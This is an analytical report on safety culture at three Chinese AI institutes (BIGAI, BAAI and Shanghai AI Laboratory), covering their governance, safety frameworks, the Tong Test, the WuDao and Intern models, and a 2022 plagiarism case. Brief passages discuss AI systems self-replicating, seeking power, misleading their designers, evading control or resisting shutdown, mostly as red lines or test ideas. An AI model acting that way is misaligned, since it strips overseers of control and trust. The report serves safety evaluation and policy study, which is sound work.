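Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who returned to China in September 2020 after 28 years in the United States, founded and directs BIGAI. He also heads Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and holds a chair at Tsinghua University. BIGAI runs a national laboratory with Peking University and a robotics laboratory with Tsinghua's automation department. Its joint doctoral students each have one supervisor at BIGAI and one at their university. A Peking University student who wanted to raise a concern about a BIGAI project outside the institute might find that the head of their school also directs BIGAI.

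BIGAI describes a division of labour in which university professors and students explore ideas freely, BIGAI combines the results into working systems, and joint laboratories with companies put those systems to use. In this description, BIGAI does not assign safety testing to any of them.

The brochure also promotes six companies and gives fundraising figures. One company, which makes software for humanoid robots, has raised more than 100 million yuan at a valuation of 1.5 billion yuan. It is unclear what share of these companies BIGAI or its staff own. If their share is large, BIGAI's non-profit status protects it from commercial pressure less than it seems to.

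### Two bombs, one satellite

In March 2023, Zhu sent a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body he belongs to. He wanted China to give AGI the importance it had given to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates parts of a report on the proposal. Zhu compared AGI's influence to an atomic bomb in information technology and expected it to disrupt military affairs as well as industry. The translated passages about his proposal do not mention safety.

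Zhu was asking for money and attention, so the omission is weak evidence about his own priorities. But the comparison presents coming second to officials as a national defeat, which makes a delay for testing hard to defend. Much less depended on NASA's launch date for its space station module, and managers still let that date affect how they dealt with the foam.

By January 2025 Zhu sounded less hurried. In *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview for a state-run news outlet, Yuan (2025) reports Zhu's criticism of the 2023 "Battle of the Hundred Models", when Chinese developers rushed out imitative products to win market share. Zhu urged China to ignore foreign narratives and follow its own route. He called for urgent reform of evaluation systems and incentives, though the article does not specify which metrics he would change. An institute that refuses to copy its rivals has one less reason to release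 a system early, but Zhu still wanted China to seize the initiative in general AI.

### How CSET and the Jamestown Foundation read BIGAI

Both of these American organisations see BIGAI as part of a state effort to win a technological competition, and both write for a US policy audience. CSET urges American and allied policymakers to follow China's AI development more closely, especially through public sources. Huey-Meei Chang and William Hannas, who wrote its study, previously worked for the CIA. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) argued that letting China gain a first-mover advantage is as dangerous as the AI safety problem "narrowly defined". They proposed a government centre to monitor foreign science, which is similar to their own work.

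CSET's summary raises concerns about AI safety because China has joined the United States and Britain in pursuing AGI, but it does not examine how BIGAI tests its systems.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, traces general AI through Chinese policy documents from 2017 to 2025. Johnson concludes that AGI is now a top-priority project for the Communist Party and presents BIGAI as an early flagship. He interprets officials' calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI as calls for AI that serves the Party's priorities for internal security and political-military integration. If he is right, BIGAI's supervisors may ask many questions about control, but mainly about whether the Party controls the AI. They could be satisfied without anyone checking whether the developers can switch it off.

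Part of Johnson's case depends on how he translates the Chinese phrase for general AI. He usually renders it as "AGI", and he treats provincial competitions for general AI applications as local steps towards AGI. According to a translator's note in CSET's English version of the Zhu interview, Chinese writers usually use the phrase to mean broadly capable AI. This weakens Johnson's claim about the Party as a whole more than his claim about BIGAI, because BIGAI itself uses the English term "AGI" and wants to build an agent with human-like abilities.

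### Small data, big task

Large language models learn from enormous quantities of text, whereas BIGAI's slogan, "small data, big task", stands for an agent that learns from few examples and can handle an unlimited range of tasks. Zhu compares language models to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and his own goal to a crow, which works out how to get what it wants. According to CSET, he considered large models methodologically misguided and too expensive to lead to AGI. That judgement now looks wrong, since companies have built far more capable systems with large models than BIGAI has without them. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found in *Wuhan's AI Development* that several of China's leading state-funded institutes were also exploring alternative routes to AGI, including agents with bodies.

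Zhu divides an agent's mind into two systems, U and V. The U system represents the state of the world and the rules of nature and society, and BIGAI associates it with capability. The V system is a value function that represents what the agent itself cares about. Zhu wants V to drive U, so that the agent finds its own tasks without waiting for instructions.

Suppose someone spills milk in a kitchen. Through U, the agent knows that milk spreads, that people slip on wet floors and that a cloth absorbs liquid. V determines how much the agent minds a dirty floor or an injured person. An agent with suitable values fetches a cloth without being asked, while one that cares only about saving energy stays where it is.

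BIGAI calls this "giving machines a heart" and says it wants general AI that is explainable, safe and good for humanity. The idea has some appeal for safety. A language model's goals, if it has any, are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. If an agent's values really were in a separate component, an inspector could examine them and an engineer could correct them.

But Zhu also wants the agent to be autonomous, so it will act on any mistake in V without waiting for an order. Developers may not notice the mistake while the agent is weak. An agent that overvalues a clean floor is a nuisance if it can only carry a cloth, but could be dangerous if it can lock people out of the kitchen. Writing values down also doesn't settle whose values they should be. BIGAI draws on Chinese philosophy, and Hannas and Chang object to the prospect of Chinese scientists giving AI "Chinese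 values".

### The Tong Test

Zhu and colleagues published the Tong Test in 2023 to measure progress towards general AI. They modelled it on developmental tests for infants. It rates an agent from level 1 to level 5 on five kinds of ability (vision, language, cognition, movement and learning) and on its values, which range from bodily needs to concern for society. The agent performs tasks in a simulated environment.

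In the 2025 interview with Yuan, Zhu presented the test as a proactive answer to problems of AI safety and governance. Measuring values alongside ability is sensible, because a strong agent with a toddler's values would clearly be dangerous. But the Tong Test treats a higher level only as progress, whereas in a safety framework a high capability score triggers restrictions. BIGAI could use its levels to set limits, for example by keeping any agent with level 4 abilities and level 2 values away from physical robots, but its brochure contains no such rule.

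BIGAI wrote the test, built the simulator, trained Tongtong and reported Tongtong's score. Independent researchers could check the score if they had access to the system.

The institute's platform can also test other developers' models. *TongSIM* (2025) describes eight types of household task, including counting objects, choosing a gift, solving a puzzle and packing luggage. Without retraining the models for the tests, the researchers gave them camera images and a description of each object and let them act until they finished or ran out of time. The tasks measure household skills such as setting a table, but do not test whether a model would help with a cyberattack or resist being shut down.

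### A value experiment in a simulated home

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes in more detail what building values into an agent involves. The experiment ran in a multi-room home with 94 objects in TongSim, BIGAI's simulator. The agent chose from a fixed list of actions for moving, handling objects, changing their state, and consuming things or relaxing.

The researchers gave each agent a personality by assigning weights to seven values, which they adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. One value covers hunger, energy and physical comfort, and another, called enrichment, covers the enjoyment of new experiences.

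A simple way to use such weights is to multiply each one by how much an action would improve that value and add up the results. Suppose a nap would improve comfort by 5 points and a book would improve enrichment by 10. An agent with a weight of 0.8 on comfort and 0.2 on enrichment scores the nap at 4 and the book at 2, so it chooses the nap. If the weights are reversed, the nap scores 1 and the book scores 8, so it chooses the book.

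This is value alignment in the sense of making behaviour match a chosen personality, and it has little bearing on severe risks. The agent can take only the actions on its list, and it lives alone, so its values never conflict with a person's. The researchers also removed "power" from Schwartz's values because an agent living alone has no one to dominate. That is reasonable for a study of household behaviour, but concerns about loss of control are largely about AI systems gaining power over people. A more relevant experiment would add a person who tries to switch the agent off, and count how often agents with different weights interfere.

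### From simulation to robots and factories

BIGAI's recent work has moved from simulation to physical robots. In March 2026 it released OmniXtreme, a control system that lets humanoid robots do backflips and martial arts kicks with a single algorithm, as Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) reports. Later that month, a major technology forum in Beijing selected BIGAI's "Tong Brain" as a notable achievement. The system combines a robot's decision-making with movement control.

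BIGAI also reports that its agents work in more than 20 industries. One monitors patients' health and safety at a branch of Peking University People's Hospital, with 95% accuracy. Another listens for leaks of molten metal in six aluminium plants, with accuracy above 90%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many emergencies the agents missed. If one recording in a thousand contained a leak, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

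The institute's most direct safety result concerns robot controllers from its joint laboratory with Tsinghua. BIGAI says the controllers violate their operating constraints less than 5% of the time. It does not specify the constraints or describe the violations, which could range from a slightly late step to a collision with a person.

### BIGAI and the six signs of safety culture

| Sign | Public evidence |
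|---|---|
| Safety framework with thresholds | Unknown; the 2026 brochure names none |
| Safety results for its own systems | A figure for robot controllers; no severe-risk tests in the brochure |
| Person or board able to stop a release | Unknown |
| Staff or budget for safety | A laboratory on AI safety and standards; size and budget unknown |
| Channels for raising concerns | Unknown |
| Independent checks | Unknown; the Tong Test is BIGAI's own |

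BIGAI probably has an ethics body, although the brochure does not name one. China's rules for new-type R&D institutions call for an advisory committee that covers research ethics, and national ethics-review rules may require more. Having such a committee would not necessarily mean that it could delay a robot or an agent.

The laboratory on AI safety and standards is the best evidence that BIGAI takes safety seriously. BIGAI's older English *About Us* page lists nine areas of research and development without mentioning safety, so the laboratory may reflect a growing interest. The three organisations that run the laboratory plan to study how to build values into an agent, how to align its output and decisions with people, and how the law should regulate the behaviour of humanoid robots. They also want to develop ethics tests and safety grades for AI.

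The laboratory has already put some of this work to use. It has advised on AI legislation and took part in the Ministry of Public Security's 2024 cyber-defence exercise, where it used a "red-team" platform that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. BIGAI does not say whose models the platform attacked, or whether anyone has used it on BIGAI's own agents. Helping a ministry find flaws in other developers' models is valuable, but it does not show how BIGAI handles flaws in its own.

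BIGAI otherwise advertises the kinds of achievements that the multitask model predicts, including papers, awards at forums, company valuations and Tongtong's appearance in the city government's annual report. This list comes from a brochure for a robotics fair, where such achievements would naturally come first, and staff may face different targets internally.

### Beijing's separate safety institutes

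The city also backs organisations whose main purpose is safety. One is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which studies how people could keep control of advanced AI, including systems more intelligent than humans. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, an account from the deputy director's research group, Liu Chao Lab, says the laboratory will test its methods on frontier AI models but does not name any.

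The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works on long-term risks and industry self-regulation. It is a new-type R&D institution like BIGAI, but the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it. Liu Chao Lab's description of the institute lists research teams from Peking and Tsinghua universities among its collaborators but does not mention BIGAI. *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) covers another body, which the city gained in March 2026.

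Separate institutes like these could make BIGAI safer. Their researchers don't need Tongtong to succeed, so they can report bad news without harming their own careers. Safety is their main work, so they earn credit for research that might count for little at an institute judged on new agents and robots. They can also compare several developers and notice when one is unusually careless. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority for similar reasons.

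That authority could also have grounded a shuttle, unlike the safety office NASA set up in 1986. The public descriptions of Beijing's safety institutes mention research, advice and cooperation, but no right to inspect BIGAI's systems or block a release. Without such a right, the institutes could make matters worse, because BIGAI's managers could reasonably assume that the city had put someone else in charge of safety, while the safety researchers worked on general methods and never saw the agents BIGAI was building.

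BIGAI has its own safety laboratory, which suggests that it has not handed over all responsibility for safety. Even so, Beijing's arrangement, as far as it is public, looks more like NASA's 1986 safety office than the authority the Columbia investigators wanted. The city could change that by making BIGAI's funding depend on outside tests and letting the testers delay a release. If the safety institute published a critical report on one of BIGAI's robots before the robot went into use, that would be good evidence that the separation was working.

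## Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Beijing's city government founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) two years before BIGAI opened. Deng reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the national science minister and the mayor attended its opening in November 2018. BIGAI's director dismisses large models as parrots, whereas BAAI trained some of China's first and still expects them to lead to AGI. BAAI also gives most of its models away, so its release decisions matter more than those about BIGAI's simulated girl.

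### Founders, board and scholars

Beijing's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian, the city's university district, set up BAAI with support from the national science ministry. ChinAI (2019), Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii as further supporters. BAAI says its founding members are leading AI companies, universities and research institutes.

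The companies also had a say in how BAAI was run. By 2021 its board included people from Baidu, Megvii and Xiaomi, along with Zhu Songchun, who by then also directed BIGAI, according to *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion parameters* (Du, 2021). The chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, was a partner at a venture capital firm. Under China's rules for new-type R&D institutions, a board selects the head and reviews the budget. Some of the people who could ask for a delay therefore worked for companies that might want the model.

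BAAI's first big programme paid individual scientists. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported that the academy would choose 100 scholars a year until 2021 and give each more than 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) a year. Funding all 300 at once would cost more than 150 million yuan a year. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor and BAAI's first dean, told the academy's 2019 conference that even the youngest scholar was not young enough, since Turing and Gödel made their great contributions at 24.

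Funding scholars instead of projects could help safety research, because scholars don't have to promise a product first. But a scholar who stays at a university still depends on it for promotion, and a city grant does little to change what the university rewards.

Ding doubted that BAAI was adding much. Huang had said in his speech that the academy released the world's largest object detection dataset, which is used to train software to find things in pictures. The paper that introduced the dataset came from Megvii and acknowledged BAAI as one of three sources of support. Ding, who called his own view cynical, described BAAI's contribution as "PR-based, let the bureaucrats believe they are doing cool AI things". He exempted its work on ethics and safety. Ding was writing before BAAI had trained a large model, and his complaint no longer holds up well as a judgement of its technical work.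 The question about credit still matters, because an institute that takes credit for a partner's dataset should also expect to answer for the dataset's faults.

### What universities cannot do and companies will not

Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) summarises an interview in which Huang said BAAI's task is "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". Huang, by then BAAI's chairman, explained this further in a 2026 interview, which Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* gives in English. He said a professor who wants to build a complete system must first raise money and assemble a team, and after a year of this the field may have moved on. Companies prefer methods that others have already shown to work. BAAI has "relatively stable funding and teams", so it can spend years on an unproven idea, and companies can invest much larger sums once it works.

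Safety testing fits this description well. Few university groups can afford to train and test a large model, and a company gains little from publishing evidence against its own product. An institute with stable funding could run the tests and publish unfavorable results. Huang does not mention safety in the 2026 interview, but the interviewer did not ask about it, and the interview was prompted by a paper in *Nature*.

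When asked how to measure progress, he answered that any finite measurement "only provides a small window" onto intelligence. But he offers fairly ordinary metrics, such as a score on a robotics benchmark, as evidence that BAAI's approach works. His final test is whether companies adopt the method. A model that BAAI held back because of a bad test result would do poorly by that standard, which is the imbalance the multitask model describes.

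Huang also argues that developers need not understand why large models work before building them. He notes that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of aerodynamics, and says that people who wait for a complete theory of AI might still be waiting in 300 years. The Wrights, however, risked mostly their own lives. Most leading developers, not just BAAI, build models without a complete theory. But if nobody can predict a model's behaviour from theory, testing is the main way to discover what it will do.

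### WuDao

BAAI became widely known through WuDao, a family of large models it unveiled in early 2021. More than 100 scientists from several institutions worked on the project. Its leader, Tang Jie, was a professor at Tsinghua and BAAI's vice director of academics, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*.

WuDao 2.0 came out on 1 June 2021, less than three months after the first version. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. WuDao used a mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many parts. Developers can add parts without using much more computing power per word, so the total number of parameters is a poor guide to how capable the model is. The number was still good publicity, and Du reports that senior people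 at BAAI could hardly talk for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI.

The launch took place at BAAI's annual conference, where Tang showed benchmarks on which parts of WuDao beat earlier systems, including models from OpenAI and Google. BAAI was already working with Alibaba's research lab on custom clothing designs, and it planned a platform for the following year that could sell access to its models. "It's the biggest, best performing few that eventually get commercialized," Huang said. Du mentions no safety tests, but this is weak evidence about BAAI because hardly any developer published tests for severe risks in 2021.

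Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that institutes like BAAI raised a different safety problem from private laboratories. He argued in *Import AI 290* (Clark, 2022) that BAAI's models would spread more evenly through China's AI industry than a company's would, because BAAI has close ties to both the government and the universities. He thought the implications for safety were vast but did not spell them out. One is that many more people can examine such a model and find its flaws, and another is that no single organisation can withdraw it.

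### When the builders leave

By 2024 several WuDao researchers were leading prominent Chinese AI start-ups, as Jiang (2024) reported in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*. Tang co-founded one of them, Zhipu AI, in 2019, before WuDao existed. Yang Zhilin, who also worked on WuDao, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Huang presents such departures as normal, calling BAAI a "first stop" for people starting an AI career in Beijing and new companies a by-product of its work.

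After departures like these, there may be nobody left at BAAI who knows a released model well. Suppose a hospital is using a model from 2021 and discovers in 2024 that it sometimes prints real patients' phone numbers, which it memorised during training. The engineer who chose the training data now works for a start-up and has no duty to answer emails about it. The supervising professor has returned to university work. BAAI's name is still on the model, but its current staff may not know what data went into it or whether anyone tested for this fault.

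An institute can prepare for the departure of a model's builders by making a post, rather than a person, responsible for each model. It can keep records of the training data and of every test, including those with embarrassing results, and give someone the authority to warn users and take down the official copy. At Texas Tech, the limit on explosives was passed on only by word of mouth, and students who were still there misunderstood it. An unwritten rule is even less likely to survive when the whole team leaves. BAAI does not seem to have said publicly who looks after a model after its builders leave.

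On a more favourable view of the departures, the researchers took their experience to where the risk was growing, since the start-ups soon built much stronger models than WuDao. Zhipu signed the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. WuDao, a 2021 model, is also too weak by today's standards to add much to severe risks. The lasting harm to BAAI is probably the loss of knowledge, since a new team will not know about problems that the old one noticed but never wrote down.

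### A survey with a hundred authors

BAAI's best-documented failure concerns research integrity and does not directly involve AI safety. It is relevant here because it left a rare public record of how the academy handled a mistake in a large joint project.

On 26 March 2022, about 100 researchers posted *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a survey of large models covering 16 topics, including governance and "reliability and security". They came from BAAI, several leading universities and companies such as Huawei and ByteDance. Some belonged to Western institutions, and Clark noticed an asterisk beside their names with the words "Produced by Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence".

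Google researcher Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues had recently written a paper about removing duplicate text from training data. One of his co-authors was reading the survey and noticed familiar passages, which turned out to be from that paper. Carlini writes in *A Case of Plagarism [sic] in Machine Learning Research* (2022) that he already had a collection of almost every paper accepted at the top machine learning conferences, so he put the text into one file and ran the group's duplicate-finding software on it.

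The software searched for strings of at least ten words that appeared in the survey and in exactly one earlier paper. This filtered out stock phrases, which would have appeared in many papers. Carlini then checked the worst cases by hand and left out cases of self-copying. The survey had taken text from at least a dozen other papers. His collection did not include papers that no conference had accepted, so there may have been more sources.

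One copied sentence suggests that little checking took place. Carlini's paper had reported that over 1% of the text most models produce is memorised training data. The survey's version, as Carlini reproduces it, omits the percent sign and refers to "over 1 of the data". It also keeps the words "we show", as if the experiment had been done for the survey.

Carlini published his findings on 8 April. On 13 April, BAAI said it had asked the authors to review the text rigorously, and promised that a panel of outside experts would investigate and that it would hold those responsible to account. An apology on Twitter followed a day later, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022). Sha Yuan, the first-named author, withdrew the survey on 20 April.

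The withdrawal is the only change that outsiders can confirm. The panel's findings do not seem to be public, so it is unknown whom BAAI held responsible or whether it changed how it approves joint papers.

Carlini asked readers not to be too harsh, and estimated that about 1% of accepted papers contain a larger share of copied text than this one. He wrote that "with 100 authors on this paper anything could have happened." He suggested that junior authors might have believed a citation was enough, or that students might have cut corners to meet a superior's deadline. Senior authors, he added, might have read the chapters and seen nothing wrong.

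Having a hundred authors may have made each person less likely to check for copied text, because they could count on more colleagues to do it. If ten people read a chapter independently, each with a 30% chance of noticing copied text, they would catch it 97% of the time, but each chapter may not have had ten readers. With 100 authors and 16 topics, each topic had about six people on average, and some of them had presumably done the copying. Everyone else could reasonably assume that the chapter's own authors had checked it.

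The same thing can happen with safety tests on a joint model, and a missing test would be harder for an outsider to detect than copied text. Carlini needed only the published text and a collection of older papers, while someone looking for a missing safety test has no earlier document to compare with. The first person known to have raised the alarm about the survey came from outside the project, which is a reason to want outside checks on models too.

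### Principles, red lines and an association

BAAI has made public commitments on safety for longer than most AI developers. In May 2019 it published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The principles state that developers should control risks by making AI systems more reliable and controllable, and they encourage continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. At the time, few public bodies discussed superintelligence in official documents. But the principles are short and general, and they set no thresholds, put no one in charge and leave more detailed guidelines for later.

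In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety and drafted a statement on red lines. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, was one of the participants, ChinaTalk reports. The statement names five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
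- substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks that cause serious harm on its own
- persistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or tendency to cross the other lines.

This is much closer to a safety framework than the 2019 principles. A developer could turn each line into a test and decide in advance what to do if a model failed. For the third line, BAAI could give chemists a set of questions about dangerous compounds, measure how much better they do with the model's help, and withhold the weights if the improvement exceeded a certain level. However, the participants signed as individuals, so Zhang's participation does not bind the academy.

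Three months later, a panel at BAAI's annual conference discussed AI safety. The American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of safety institutes, and several Chinese panellists said they would like China to have one. The government-backed China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, with BAAI as a member. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traced the association's origins and found that its main function was to represent China abroad and advise the government. The association did not test models itself and imposed no requirements on Chinese developers.

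Some members, including BAAI, do test models. Across the members, the tests range from checking for content that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image to checking whether a model would explain how to make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Membership is good evidence that BAAI's leaders want to take part in international discussions of severe risks, but it provides no check on BAAI's releases because the association has no power to inspect them.

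### Recent models and the six signs

BAAI's main recent models are Emu3, which the academy described in *Nature* in early 2026, and its successor Emu3.5, released in 2025. Both treat text, images and video as sequences of small units and learn by predicting the next one, as a language model does with words. BAAI also adapted Emu3 to control a robot arm. Huang says Emu3.5 has begun to predict how objects behave in the physical world.

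Models like these need partly different tests from chatbots. Someone could use them to make convincing videos of events that never happened, and a robot that acts on a wrong prediction could injure someone. Huang's plans are more relevant to severe risks. He wants to train models on data from scientific experiments and measurements of molecules, because he thinks ordinary language data is running out. A model that was good at chemistry would help drug developers, but it could also help someone make a chemical weapon. BAAI would need its thresholds before training such a model, since it could not recall the weights afterwards.

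| Sign | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety framework with thresholds | Unknown; the 2019 principles contain none |
| Safety results for its own models | Unknown; Huang gives none when discussing Emu3 and Emu3.5 |
| Person or board able to stop a release | Unknown |
| Staff or budget for safety | Some staff evaluate models; number and budget unknown |
| Channels for raising concerns | Unknown |
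| Independent checks | Unknown; the association does not inspect releases |

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) runs the FlagEval test platform, so it has software for testing models and staff who know how to test them. Those staff are its strongest safety asset. BAAI could run its own models through the platform's safety questions and publish the results with little extra work. It could also publish a safety framework, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory has done.

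It is unknown whether the Beijing AI Principles have influenced any release. Neither the principles nor a decision that followed from them appears in Du's account of WuDao 2.0 or Huang's account of the Emu models. An influence is still possible, because news reports and interviews often leave out such details. Clear evidence would be a model card with one of the principles, the test BAAI used to apply it, and what the team changed as a result.

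### The US Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Department of Commerce added BAAI to its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to send it goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules. BAAI was one of more than 50 Chinese organisations that the department added for allegedly acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025).

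BAAI said it was shocked that the United States had listed a "private non-profit" research institution, and called the decision wrong and without factual basis. The word "private" is a little surprising for an institute that a city government set up, but it may refer to legal form, since a new-type R&D institution can register as a "private non-enterprise unit" even if most of its money is public. Neither the label nor the funding shows whether the American allegation is true.

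The academy also defended itself by citing its part in international dialogues on AI safety and its open research, as Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. It said it had released about 200 models, which had been downloaded more than 600 million times. Openness is a better defence against the charge of secrecy than against the charge of military use, because armies can download open weights too.

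The listing could make cooperation on safety harder. Export rules generally don't cover published research, so American and Chinese scientists can still read each other's papers and meet at conferences. But the rules can restrict sharing unpublished testing software or controlled chips with BAAI, and a cautious university lawyer may advise against joint work even where it is legal. There seems to be no public record of a safety project being cancelled or moved because of the listing, and such an effect would be hard to isolate. Less than three months after the listing, Singer and colleagues thought that cooperation with the United States already faced obstacles from hawkish attitudes in both countries, the American government's emphasis on AI's opportunities over its risks, and doubts about the future of the American testing institute.

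## Shanghai AI Laboratory

The city of Shanghai founded the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020. It has published a safety framework with thresholds, which neither BIGAI nor BAAI seems to have done, and its researchers have tested 31 models from other developers for severe risks. The laboratory also trains its own large models and releases their weights for free. Its model reports are therefore a good place to check whether an institute that is strong in safety research applies that research in practice.

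### Backers, partners and director

The laboratory is a new-type R&D institution, like BIGAI. MERICS says state-backed laboratories of this kind have excellent resources and world-leading staff, but gives no budget for this one. It is unclear how much the city pays, for how long, and whether the money comes with targets.

The laboratory has worked with companies and universities from early on. It developed its first large language model, InternLM, with the company SenseTime and universities in Shanghai and Hong Kong. For a newer model, Intern-S1, it took Qwen3, an open-weight model from the e-commerce company Alibaba, and trained it further on scientific material. Alibaba does not seem to have taken part in the project, but its decisions about training data and safeguards still affect Intern-S1.

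Zhou Bowen has directed the laboratory since July 2024. He was previously chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group, then ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com, and he also has a post at Tsinghua University. MERICS describes him as a proponent of AGI who wants strong safety guardrails around its development. In his first speech as director, he called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety and compared AGI to nuclear fusion, whereas BIGAI's director had compared it to an atomic bomb. Zhou's comparison fits the view that safety and capability have to develop together, because a fusion reactor produces nothing useful unless it can contain its fuel.

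### The AI-45° Law

Zhou and three colleagues turned this view into a principle in December 2024 in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A developer who improves both at the same rate moves along a line at 45 degrees. The "law" is a recommendation with no means of enforcement. Its definition allows some flexibility "within a defined range", but does not specify the width of the range or a unit for either axis.

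The paper calls the current situation "crippled AI" because capability has grown much faster than safety. The red lines are in the lower right of the graph, where models are very capable and poorly protected. Yang and colleagues take these lines from the scientists' statement that BAAI's founding chairman helped to draft. A yellow line before the red lines is meant as an early warning. Models need only basic tests until they cross the yellow line, after which they need much stronger evidence that they are safe.

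Yang and colleagues also sort safety methods into three layers. In the first, developers train a model on examples of good behaviour. In the second, people can inspect the model's reasoning and intervene in it. In the third, the model examines its own decisions by working out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. They then define five levels of trustworthiness and put the laboratory's own InternLM on the lowest, along with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Only OpenAI's o1 reached the second level. This was a frank judgement of their employer's model, though they based it on the methods developers used, not on tests of the models' behaviour.

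The law is appealing as a slogan but hard to measure, because the angle depends on the units. According to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory's report on its largest model, the score on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 86.0% for Intern-S1 to 93.1% for its successor. Suppose that the share of dangerous requests the models refuse rose from 98% to 99% over the same period (an invented figure). The angle is the arctangent of the safety gain divided by the capability gain:

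| How to measure progress | Capability gain | Safety gain | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7.1 | 1.0 | 8° |
| Number of times the error rate halves | 1.02 | 1.00 | 44° |

Both rows describe the same two models. In the first row, safety lags far behind. In the second, mathematical errors fall from 14.0% to 6.9% and failures to refuse fall from 2% to 1%. Both rates roughly halve, so the developer is almost exactly on the line.

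Equal rates would not be enough if safety starts out behind, because the gap would stay the same. The two axes also overlap, since a model that gets better at finding flaws in software becomes both more capable and more dangerous in the wrong hands.

A more practical rule would drop the angle and have the developer decide, before training a model, how much protection each dangerous ability would require. For instance, the developer could set how many hours outside experts must spend trying and failing to get past the safeguards. The laboratory's framework is closer to this approach because it treats each risk separately.

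### How the framework assesses a risk

The laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. They have since produced a second version. The framework has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing each risk, evaluating the result, reducing the risk, and governance.

AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety research team, runs a website for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which divides risks into four groups by source. Misuse comes from malicious people outside the developer. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from mistakes by operators or models, and systemic risks from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it.

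Assessors analyse a risk by looking at the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For example, the enabling capability might be a model's skill at correcting mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the threat source might be someone who wants to make a toxin but lacks the training. In one deployment environment, a company runs the model for registered hospital researchers and records what they ask. The risk is much higher if anyone can download the model, even though its capability is the same, because nobody can then refuse the request or notice it.

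A red line is an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable. One of the biological red lines, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. The two lines create three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model in the normal way and keeps monitoring it.
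- **Yellow:** the developer strengthens the safeguards and controls who can use the model and how.
- **Red:** the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

Developers should make the assessment more than once. They predict a model's abilities before training, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

A developer could comply with the red-zone rule by cancelling a release while continuing to train the model. That addresses misuse by outsiders but would do little about a model that evades control inside the developer's own computers. Accounts also differ on how strict the rule is. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says that crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions, while the laboratory's own 2025 study treats suspension as necessary. Governance is the framework's last stage, but it is unclear who at the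 laboratory could order a suspension, or whether Zhou could overrule that person.

### Who has to follow it

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* presents the framework as an example for developers of general-purpose models to adopt, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it the laboratory's "own risk mitigation strategy". Both could be right, since an institute can write a policy for its field and follow it too. Releasing an untested model would break a promise only if the framework is also the laboratory's own policy, in which case the public should be able to see an assessment of each major model.

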